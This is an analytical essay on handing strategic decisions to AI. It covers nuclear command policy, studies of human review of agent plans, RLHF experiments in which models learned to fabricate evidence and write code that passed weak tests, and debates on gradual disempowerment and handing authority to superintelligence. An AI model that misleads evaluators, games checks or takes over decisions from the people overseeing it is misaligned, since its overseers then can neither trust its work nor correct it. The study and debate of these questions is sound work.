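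Engineers in aviation and nuclear power handle this kind of question by writing a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for one particular use, with evidence that an outsider can audit. A safety case for a model that advises on escalation would have to list the model's known failures and show how the staff would catch each one. It would need results from the same crisis with and without a deadline, since a tester who saw only GPT-5.2's open-ended games would have judged it cautious. It would also need to cover different languages, sudden accidents and situations in which the user's side is losing. Even then, the evidence would come from simulations, so it could show that the model's advice is consistent and responds to the right facts, but not that following the advice would prevent a war.

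Models can be useful in wargames without replacing a leader. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to write scenarios, help players think through what an opponent might do, and search hundreds of pages of notes for places where players' decisions didn't match their reasons. People can check most of that work against the game or its records.

### Who decides on nuclear use

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and it includes no way for either country to verify that the other complies.

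In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The annual defense law that Congress passed in December 2024 includes a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon made a broader promise to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for those that carry it out. A new administration can replace such a review without asking Congress.

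The principle still had wide support in 2026. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to play a growing part in choosing targets, assessing the risk of escalation and communicating during a crisis. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent how wargames can map AI nuclear dangers*, expects large nuclear states to leave the final say mostly with people because they worry about losing control. He considers it just as important to find out where AI could make those people's decisions worse.

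A rule about the final decision leaves most of that influence untouched. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to reports that an enemy is arming its missiles. One program has rated the reports as credible. Another has reduced dozens of possible responses to four, and a third puts the chance that a nuclear threat would make the enemy back down at 80%. The president believes that a failed threat would do three times as much harm as a successful one would do good. If p is the chance of success, the threat is worth making only when

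p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3, or p > 0.75

The president makes the threat if the program's estimate is 80%, but not if it is 27%, the rate at which conditional threats worked in Payne's games. A person makes the decision in both cases, as the rule requires, but the program's estimate determines what that decision is. There have been far too few nuclear crises to check whether such estimates are accurate. The president also can't choose a response that the second program removed from the list. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes it less likely that anyone will ask for the full list.

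The rule also doesn't cover conventional attacks that could lead to nuclear ones. A planning tool might recommend bombing a radar station because it guides the enemy's fighters. If the station also warns of incoming missiles, the enemy may mistake its loss for the start of a nuclear attack, even though no president has made a nuclear decision.

Governments may even have a reason to weaken the rule. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people then have less control. A government could gain leverage in a crisis just by hinting that its response no longer depends on a person, and its rivals would have no reliable way to check.

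## What happens when people review and approve a model's plan

The president in the nuclear example has ten minutes to accept or reject an estimate. People who review a model's plans at work usually have more time and less at stake, but they also have to decide how much to check. Two large studies from 2026 describe what people now hand over to a model and what they still decide themselves.

### What people hand over

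Claude Code is a programming tool in which Claude reads files, writes code and runs commands for the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

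These shares count every decision equally, so choosing the whole approach counts no more than choosing a minor feature. They also depend heavily on whether Claude or the user gets credit for a decision when Claude suggests it and the user replies "yes". The study leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so people probably make a smaller share of decisions across all use of the tool than these averages suggest.

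In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford instead studied ordinary chatbot use, drawing on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. Claude sorted the conversations by whether an error could be undone, who would see the result and how much harm an error could do.

| Tier | What it covers | Share of conversations with a task |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private tasks that the user can fully undo | 20% |
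| Operational | Tasks inside a team, with moderate stakes | 24% |
| Consequential | Tasks that affect outsiders, are hard to undo or could be costly inside the organization | 44% |
| High stakes | Irreversible tasks, or those with major public, financial or legal effects | 12% |

The top two tiers add up to 56% of the conversations that contained a task to classify, but 34% of all conversations contained none. Consequential tasks therefore made up about 37% of all conversations, although Anthropic summarizes the result as "over half of Claude conversations". The definition is also so broad that a routine email to a customer could count as consequential because it affects an outsider, and few of these tasks can have been strategic decisions.

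Claude judged that the person led and the model assisted in 72% of conversations. People used the model's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about ephemeral tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes tasks. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were also nearly twice as long. People may check more when more is at stake. But harder tasks also take longer to discuss, and people can rewrite a text without checking its facts.

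The classifications are less certain than the sample size suggests. Shao and colleagues labeled ten public conversations by hand for each question they wanted Claude to answer. A small Claude model agreed with their labels 56% of the time at first, and they reworded the questions until it agreed on all ten. Perfect agreement on the examples used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on a quarter of a million others. According to Anthropic, some questions that had worked well on the public conversations produced misleading categories on real ones. For privacy reasons, no outside researcher could read the real conversations to find such errors.

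According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company drew the study's sample, paid for the analysis and reviewed the Stanford team's draft for accuracy, but had no say in the conclusions.

### Reviewing a whole plan in advance

An agent may take dozens of actions to complete a task. If it asks permission for each one, users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*. Claude Code therefore offers Plan Mode, in which Claude shows the user its whole plan before it does anything. The user can edit and approve the plan, and can still interrupt later. Anthropic says users most want to judge the overall strategy, but it gives no figures on whether they catch more mistakes when they review a whole plan.

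In one of the company's examples, from a related product called Claude Cowork, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans to transcribe each photo, pick out the amount and vendor, assign a category and submit the expense through the employer's system.

A user who reviews this plan before approving it can see that Claude will submit the expenses without asking her again, and she may notice that the plan ignores foreign currencies. But the plan doesn't show that the hotel cost more than her company allows per night. In Anthropic's example, the problem appears when the system flags the charge. Claude might then find that it doesn't have the limit and ask whether to look up the expense policy.

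Suppose Claude also reads a $71 taxi receipt as $17. The system accepts the smaller amount, and the user loses $54 without any warning. No review of the plan could have caught this, because the plan was fine and the mistake came later. But a reviewer who had filed many expense claims could have prevented the hotel problem by telling Claude to read the policy first.

An assistant can carry out a good plan badly. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an older model, for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise each step as the assistant carried it out, some could do both and some neither. In one task the plan was flawless, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people couldn't supervise the steps, the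 assistant got the right result 3% to 6% of the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. When they could supervise, the rate was 22% to 23%.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising agents during execution because people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) gives the example of an agent that was updating a spreadsheet of reviews. It read the existing entries but never used them to filter out old reviews. People could hardly tell this from the finished spreadsheet, but a display of the agent's steps made it visible.

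Watching every step would take up much of the time that the agent saves. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent must ask the user about any unresolved choice with serious consequences before starting work that depends on it. After carrying out the plan, the agent reviews failures, changes and results before reporting. This process would probably bring up the hotel limit. It might not catch the mistake in the taxi fare, because the agent reviews its own work and could misread the receipt again.

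### When a wrong answer is convincing

Participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment trusted the three flawed plans almost as readily as the three sound ones. He et al. scored how well people's trust matched the quality of each plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who trusted every plan would score 1 on the sound plans and 0 on the flawed ones. Group averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for the sound plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed ones.

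People who could edit the plans made them slightly worse on average, mostly by changing plans that had no faults. Editing clearly improved only one plan, in which a single step contained two actions and the assistant carried out just one of them. The share of correct results on that task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. The participants were paid online workers who earned a bonus of five pence per good plan, so they had little reason to study each plan closely.

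In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of approval training. They studied two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. The other wrote programs, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

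| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly changed how often the answers were correct. The story model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests the students thought of.

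The experiment behind this widely known result had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

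Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer base model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned very little and didn't trade accuracy for reward. They didn't correct the other two versions of the experiment or repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on users' feedback has led real products to mislead people, but doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how often ordinary approval training does so.

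The flawed version still resembles a common situation, since a judge who scores the lock company's two memos without knowing about the insurers' list is like a reward model that hasn't read the story. It is unclear whether training on that judge's scores would make a model more persuasive, because the newer model didn't show that pattern when the stories were cut.

### Errors that nothing flags

More recent experiments have looked at how people check an agent's finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but broke a stated requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned participants that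 the check covered only basic functions.

Participants readily found the errors that the check had exposed, but they missed 43 of the 71 silent ones (61%). In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the final program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was hardly any higher when they had found the error. If 20 of every 100 programs from an agent had silent errors, reviewers who missed them at this rate would leave about 12 of the 20 faulty.

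The time people spent predicted whether they had found a silent error better than their confidence did. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they found the error and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, so we can't conclude that five more minutes of reading would have been enough to find it. The successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

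The results look like automation bias, but the experiment can't establish it because all the code came from the agent. We don't know whether the same people would have checked a colleague's code more carefully, and people often miss errors in each other's work too. For an organization that relies on review, a missed error does the same harm whether or not automation bias caused it.

A better display of the agent's work may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers built an interface that listed the requirements of a task and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

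Some people let the model make the judgment for them. Anthropic searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of this, using classifiers that agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. The risk was about eight times as high for personal matters, such as relationships and health, as for technical tasks. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner has no equivalent of a software test to check the answer against. However, the conversations seldom include what people did afterward.

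### What improves review

Knowledge of the subject has the clearest effect on how many errors reviewers catch. In the Python experiment, beginners caught 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

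Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Code. Sessions by novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. But Claude rated people's expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A session that went well could therefore have made its user look more expert.

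Expertise helps most when a plan's fault is visible to someone who knows what to look for. But the expert researchers who rated research ideas in advance couldn't pick out the ones that would work.

A separate verifier can make up for a reviewer's lack of time or knowledge, as it does for block puzzles. In the Python experiment, a failed check alerted even weak programmers to a fault. But a check that covers only part of the task can mislead, because people may take a pass as proof that everything works. A useful report would therefore list what the verifier hasn't tested. For the taxi receipt, a second program could compare the submitted total with the payments on the company's credit card, which would catch the $54 even if the user and Claude both missed it.

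Where no such program exists, software can make the reviewer answer a question before approving. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They had 214 people review a model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group answered no questions.

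People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They did significantly better than the group with what-if questions but not than the control group, so the study doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so their opinion is a poor guide to what works.

A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. In it, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of an accurate review. It also shows the tasks with planted errors as easier to judge, while the simple percentages show they were harder. One possible explanation is that accurate and inaccurate answers were swapped in the analysis. If so, the questions about assumptions helped considerably, but otherwise they may have done harm.

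Reviewers can also argue against the plan. Ghosh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. These participants relied on the AI significantly less than people who saw only its explanations, but many people found the most effective measures frustrating. At the lock company, someone could assume the launch had failed and list possible reasons. The list might well include "Customers couldn't insure the lock", which the company could check with one call to an insurer.

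A second model could write the case against the plan, but the reviewer would then have to judge its objections. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to critique a conversation in which nothing went wrong, it will still find something, however small, so a list of objections doesn't show that a plan is bad. The reviewer could ask for the same critique of the rival plan and compare the most serious objection to each. Someone also has to act on the criticism. Kirgis and colleagues had agents write papers, and when an AI reviewer found real faults in them, the agents mostly added caveats.

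Reviewers can also ask for predictions that they can score later. For example, the lock company's six-page plan might include a forecast of an 80% chance of selling 500 locks to customers by month six. If sales fall short, the forecast gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One bad score could be bad luck, but after several dozen plans the company would know whether to trust an 80% forecast from this model. Asking for a forecast may also help before the launch, because estimating sales requires asking what customers need before they will buy.

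Dissanayake and colleagues tested something similar on a small scale. Their participants rated their confidence after each task and saw the true results halfway through the experiment. In the second half, they caught 51% of the silent errors, up from 28% in the first. Practice could explain some or all of this improvement. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so one round of feedback may have improved their checking without making them better judges of their own work.

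### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

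Article 14 explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system recommends decisions to people. The experiments give some reason to doubt that awareness is enough. Participants in the Python experiment knew the automatic check was incomplete but still missed most of the silent errors. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held beforehand, one person admitted to knowingly accepting work without proper checks and called this a problem of discipline, not awareness.

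Article 14 goes further for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second reviewer helps less when an error is hard for everyone to see. In the Python experiment, the share of people who resolved the silent error ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. At those rates, at least one of two independent reviewers would catch about 15% of errors like the hardest one and about 94% of errors like the easiest.

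These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products covered by EU safety rules, such as toys. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. A chatbot that advises a company on entering a foreign market is not normally high-risk, so Article 14 will not require anyone to check the lock company's plan.

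## Which decisions should stay with people, and why

No law requires anyone to check the lock company's plan, so its owners must decide how much to leave to a model. The model could list the options, choose one, or even change course later without asking. There are six main arguments for keeping strategic decisions with people. Some are reasons for a person to choose the goal, while others are only reasons to make sure someone can stop the plan.

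Letting a system make decisions is different from trusting it not to do harm. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, calls the first decision handoff and the second trust handoff, and points out that either can happen without the other. The lock company's owners have handed over a lot of trust if an agent can empty the company's bank account, even if they make every decision themselves. If they let a model pick delivery routes within a small fixed budget, they have handed over decisions but very little trust.

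### Results that come too late to check

People usually trust an adviser with a decision because they have seen how the adviser's earlier decisions turned out. Strategic decisions leave few results to judge by, and luck and competitors affect all of them. If trust depends on past results, nobody has good grounds for leaving a strategic decision to a model.

Even after ten years, a company would learn little from its own results about how good a model's strategic advice is. Suppose it makes two strategic decisions a year, always follows the model's advice and learns each result after three years. After ten years it has 14 results. If 10 of those decisions were good, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from 42% to 92%. By then the company would also have replaced the model several times.

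But the same reasoning applies to people. Few chief executives have made 14 major decisions with clear results, and the experts who rated research ideas in advance couldn't pick out the effective ones. If neither the person nor the model has a usable record, the model's lack of one is no reason to prefer the person.

One reply is that people have long experience of how managers fail, and have created boards, audits and fixed terms of office to limit the damage. Models fail in less familiar ways, such as ordering the same bundle of vending machine products six times. This justifies extra caution for now, but less as experience grows. Getting results sooner is more useful, as in the half-page plan, where the company places two hundred trial locks in shops before committing to anything. A model can propose a trial as easily as a person can, so late results are a better reason to take small steps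 than to leave the decision to people.

### Predictions and goals

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay treat AI as a cheap source of predictions. A decision also requires judgment, by which they mean working out what the decision-maker values. They conclude, mainly from military examples, that cheaper predictions make human judgment more important. The standard formula for a rational choice keeps the two apart. The decision-maker picks the action a with the highest value of

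Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum covers every possible outcome o, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome after action a, and U(o) is how much the decision-maker values it. A better forecaster improves P but doesn't supply U.

Suppose the lock company can make its export locks at home for a profit of $600,000 a year, or move production abroad, earn $900,000 and lay off 12 people. Even if both forecasts are perfect, the owners learn only that keeping each job costs $25,000 a year. They still have to decide whether a job is worth that much to them.

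A model could also try to predict what the owners would decide after a month of thought, and it might be right if they have twice turned down similar moves. It might even reason about values better than they do. An essay from the research organization Forethought argues that if people hand decisions to AI at all, they should choose systems that philosophize carefully and may depart from current practice. Its author worries that AI might otherwise lock in this century's moral beliefs.

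However, a prediction of each person's wishes doesn't settle what a group should do. Suppose the company has three equal owners who care about profit, jobs and staying independent of lenders:

| Owner | Most important | Next | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Profit | Jobs | Independence |
| Ben | Jobs | Independence | Profit |
| Carla | Independence | Profit | Jobs |

Two of the three owners put profit above jobs, two put jobs above independence, and two put independence above profit. Even perfect predictions of all three rankings would not yield a majority favorite, so the owners need to accept some procedure for deciding. This argument is weaker for a single owner with steady preferences, who could reasonably let a model act on its prediction of what she wants and correct it when it is wrong.

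### Someone to answer for the decision

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual view that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. The makers and users of a machine that learns can't fully do either, so there may be nobody to fairly blame for what it does. Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*, arguing that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself. He thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

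But organizations already answer for conduct they don't control in detail. A delivery company pays for the damage its drivers cause, even if it trained them well. The lock company's owners could accept liability in advance for whatever the model decides, and a law could require them to buy insurance. Everyone harmed by a decision would then receive compensation.

People want more than money from someone who is answerable for a decision. An employee who loses her job may also want an explanation and a chance to have the decision changed if the explanation is wrong, and an insurer can't offer either.

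*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions that go beyond compensation. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

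Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A well-tested routing program could meet both when it sends a van down a side street. But a director who signs the six-page plan and can't explain why anyone would buy the locks before month nine fails the tracing condition, even though she made the decision. Accountability therefore requires a person who understands the plan, which a signature doesn't guarantee.

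### Consent and the chance to object

Some decisions bind people who can't easily leave, such as the citizens of a country. On one view, power over such people is acceptable only if they have agreed to it, or can at least object and get an answer. A model's decision fails this test if nobody can explain or overturn it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) considers the extreme case of AI directing the whole of society. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a society, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

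However, voters might consent to a model making decisions that affect everyone. Parliaments let independent central banks set interest rates, and most people accept this even though they never elected the bankers. If voters gave the same job to a model after an open debate, its decisions would seem equally legitimate.

A parliament can also take the job back, by changing the law or appointing other governors. Dean Ball, who heads the strategic futures team at OpenAI but writes here for himself, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that such powers have been effective because rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can replace the soldiers and officials, and data centers can provide the revenue, a government may no longer need to bargain with its people. Citizens could then still have the legal right to withdraw their consent but no way to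 enforce it.

Requiring consent therefore allows people to delegate many decisions to models. A city council could let a model time the traffic lights, as long as residents can complain to someone with the power to change the timing.

### Ten firms with the same adviser

Suppose ten firms each face a 40% chance that their strategy fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

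0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that all ten follow identical advice from one model, and that the advice alone decides the result. They succeed or fail together, so all ten fail 40% of the time. Each firm's risk is the same as before, and on average four of the ten still fail, so no firm would notice the difference in its own forecasts.

Real firms fall somewhere in between. Let s be the chance that one shared cause decides all ten results, and suppose that the results are otherwise independent. Then

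P(all fail) = s × 0.4 + (1 − s) × 0.4¹⁰

| Chance of a shared cause (s) | Average number of failures | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 4 | 4% |
| 50% | 4 | 20% |
| 100% | 4 | 40% |

Even a 10% chance of a shared cause makes all ten firms failing about 380 times as likely as it would be with independent results. This matters most when society needs at least one success. If the ten firms were developing vaccines for the same disease, independent plans would almost always produce at least one, but identical plans would produce none 40% of the time. Using models from several developers may not help much, since the seven models in the Harvard Business Review study mostly gave the same strategic advice.

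People copy each other too, and many banks bought similar mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A shared model might also be worth the risk if it makes fewer mistakes. If it cut each firm's chance of failure from 40% to 10%, the average number of failures among ten firms would fall from four to one. Suppose the firms fail independently under human plans but all together under the shared model. Suppose also that each failure does 1 unit of harm, and losing all ten firms does an extra X because customers have nowhere else to go. The average harm is then 4 + 0.0001X with human plans and 1 + 0.1X with the shared model, so the shared model is better unless X is more than about 30.

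No single firm has a reason to take X into account, because each does best by following the model with the lowest risk, even if this leaves customers with no supplier one time in ten. Regulators could require some firms to use different models, or they could keep a reserve supplier. Human decisions are one source of variety, but probably not the cheapest, so shared mistakes are a stronger argument for diversity than for human control.

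### Decisions that are hard to take back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people to work, fight and pay taxes. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, although each replacement may look sensible to the organization that makes it. People who have lost economic influence will also find it harder to defend their political influence.

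The same thing can happen inside a single company. *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay* gives the example of the power company AES, where AI agents cut audits from fourteen days to one hour. If a company then lets its auditors go, it will have nobody who can do the work without the agents or notice if the agents start doing it badly.

A calculation shows how much reversibility is worth. Suppose a company can hand its purchasing to a model for 20 years. There is an 80% chance that this saves $1 million a year and a 20% chance that it loses $5 million a year. If the company can stop after one bad year, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

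0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15

If it can't stop, the expected result is

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4

The model is equally good in both cases, but only the reversible arrangement is worth making.

Handing power to AI may be less permanent than people fear. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* lists reasons why AI systems might return it. They might have finished a limited task, or find that they could not stay trustworthy if they became more capable. They might even notice that they are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers did not intend, and be honest enough to give up power.

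In all of these cases, though, the AI decides whether people get control back. Owners who can dismiss a manager are safer than owners who hope the manager will resign. The essay advises people not to dismantle human decision-making institutions in the meantime. Following that advice means paying people to practice skills that may look redundant for years.

### What it costs to keep decisions

People who want to delegate more can point out that human strategists also favor what sounds right. In *Can we strategy?*, Kattel (2026) describes much organizational planning as a performance. He writes that when strategy becomes impossible, managers either plan and measure more or merge units, centralize functions and cut staff, which keeps everyone busy and looks like action. Digital tools supply so much data that any of these steps makes sense under some assumptions. Kattel draws on his own experience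 and doesn't measure how often this happens. Still, a company should compare a model's plans with the ones executives actually make, not with those of an ideal executive.

Human review also takes time. Suppose the lock company expects to earn $75,000 a month in the new market and its board needs four months to study the plan, which costs $300,000 in lost profit. Suppose also that one plan in five has a hidden fault that would cost $2 million, and that the board catches 39% of them, the rate at which programmers caught silent errors in the Python experiment. The review then saves, on average,

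0.2 × 0.39 × $2,000,000 = $156,000

which is about half of what it costs. A one-week call to insurers would have been a better use of the board's time. Delay can also cost lives. If a new treatment would save 1,000 people a year, three extra months of approval cost about 250 lives, and the approval is worthwhile only if it prevents greater harm.

The person's approval may also mean very little, as with the president whose choice about a nuclear threat depended on a program's estimate. A reader commenting on *Types of Handoff to AIs* calls a similar case "decision handoff in disguise". *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* goes further and argues that people who nominally have control but can't exercise it have already lost it. Reviewers often miss faults that haven't been pointed out to them, so requiring a signature on every decision could slow an organization down without giving it the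 benefit of human control. The organization would do better to pick a few decisions and give people the time and knowledge to make them properly.

Competitive pressure is harder to answer. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people who use AI. If human involvement only slows the business down, its owners have a strong incentive to take their "hands off the wheel". Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that refusing to defer to AI will become less competitive as the systems improve.

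A company that on principle leaves decisions to a slow committee may lose customers to one that delegates them to a model. It can avoid some of this pressure by having people make only the decisions where speed matters little. A company that enters one new market every two years can usually spare a few weeks to choose it, though not the four months in the example above. Where speed matters, only a rule that binds every competitor can remove the advantage of delegating, and each competitor needs a way to check that the others comply.

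### If a model planned better than anyone

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that make avoidable mistakes. Suppose instead that a model planned better than any person and everyone had good reason to believe it. People would no longer have to keep a decision because its results take a long time to arrive, since they would already have good reason to trust the model's planning. In reality, a company would have to infer the model's skill at market entry from tasks with quicker results, and that inference might be wrong.

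It would still matter to society if many firms made the same mistakes, but using human planners would be an expensive way to avoid that. If the model could produce several good plans that differed from one another, the firms could each take a different one.

Someone would still have to answer for the decision, and that would become harder. The better the model's plans are, the less likely directors are to be able to follow its reasoning. They might still take responsibility for choosing the model, setting its limits and paying for any harm, as owners do now with specialists they don't fully understand. Whether this satisfies the tracing condition depends on how much understanding the condition requires.

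The arguments about goals, consent and reversibility depend least on the model making mistakes. Even if a model planned excellently, its skill wouldn't determine how three owners should settle a disagreement about what they want, or give it authority over people who never agreed to obey it. Reversibility may become more important with such a model, because people would rely on it for more things and get less practice at deciding for themselves.

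In a New York Times essay, published in Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine pressing a button that makes China far more powerful than every other country. In return, they get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever before, but they can never reverse the decision. People who would refuse may value control apart from the results it brings. They may also distrust China, so the example doesn't prove that people would refuse the same offer from a trusted AI.

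In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Ball argued that people should keep this control because of humanity's history of building civilization. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that this defense has no account of virtue or value. The argument from consent doesn't need such an account, since its premise is only that people have to live under the decisions.

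### The dispute over handing authority to AI

AI companies argued publicly over these questions in late 2026. The dispute was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "handover", the idea of people giving it authority over society's future.

In early November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". He added that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On November 25, the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that some Anthropic employees close to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed people will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes that report and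 Anthropic's denial.

Amodei replied the same day, and NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints his statement in full. He wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He argued that supporters of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. His objection would therefore apply even to a model that governed better than people do.

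Amodei distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He expected automating these tasks to save many lives, but thought it might need limits where it threatens jobs or lets AI improve itself too quickly. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also rejected a "handover" of society to AI, according to NDTV Profit. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a more specific proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and they say the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one with the goals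 people intend it to have, if it is far beyond their understanding.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. A limit on perplexity would restrict how capable a model can become, but a company could still let a model that complies with the limit make all of its decisions. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman wants companies to prevent both accidental and intentional transfers of control. Preventing accidental transfers would also require rules about which decisions a model may make.

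None of these executives defended handing government over to AI. The clearest support came from the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes as writing that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction". Redwood Research presents a narrower case, in which developers defer to AI systems on managing the risks of AI because controlling highly capable systems will become infeasible. The author thinks it would be safest to do this with systems only a little above the minimum capability needed.

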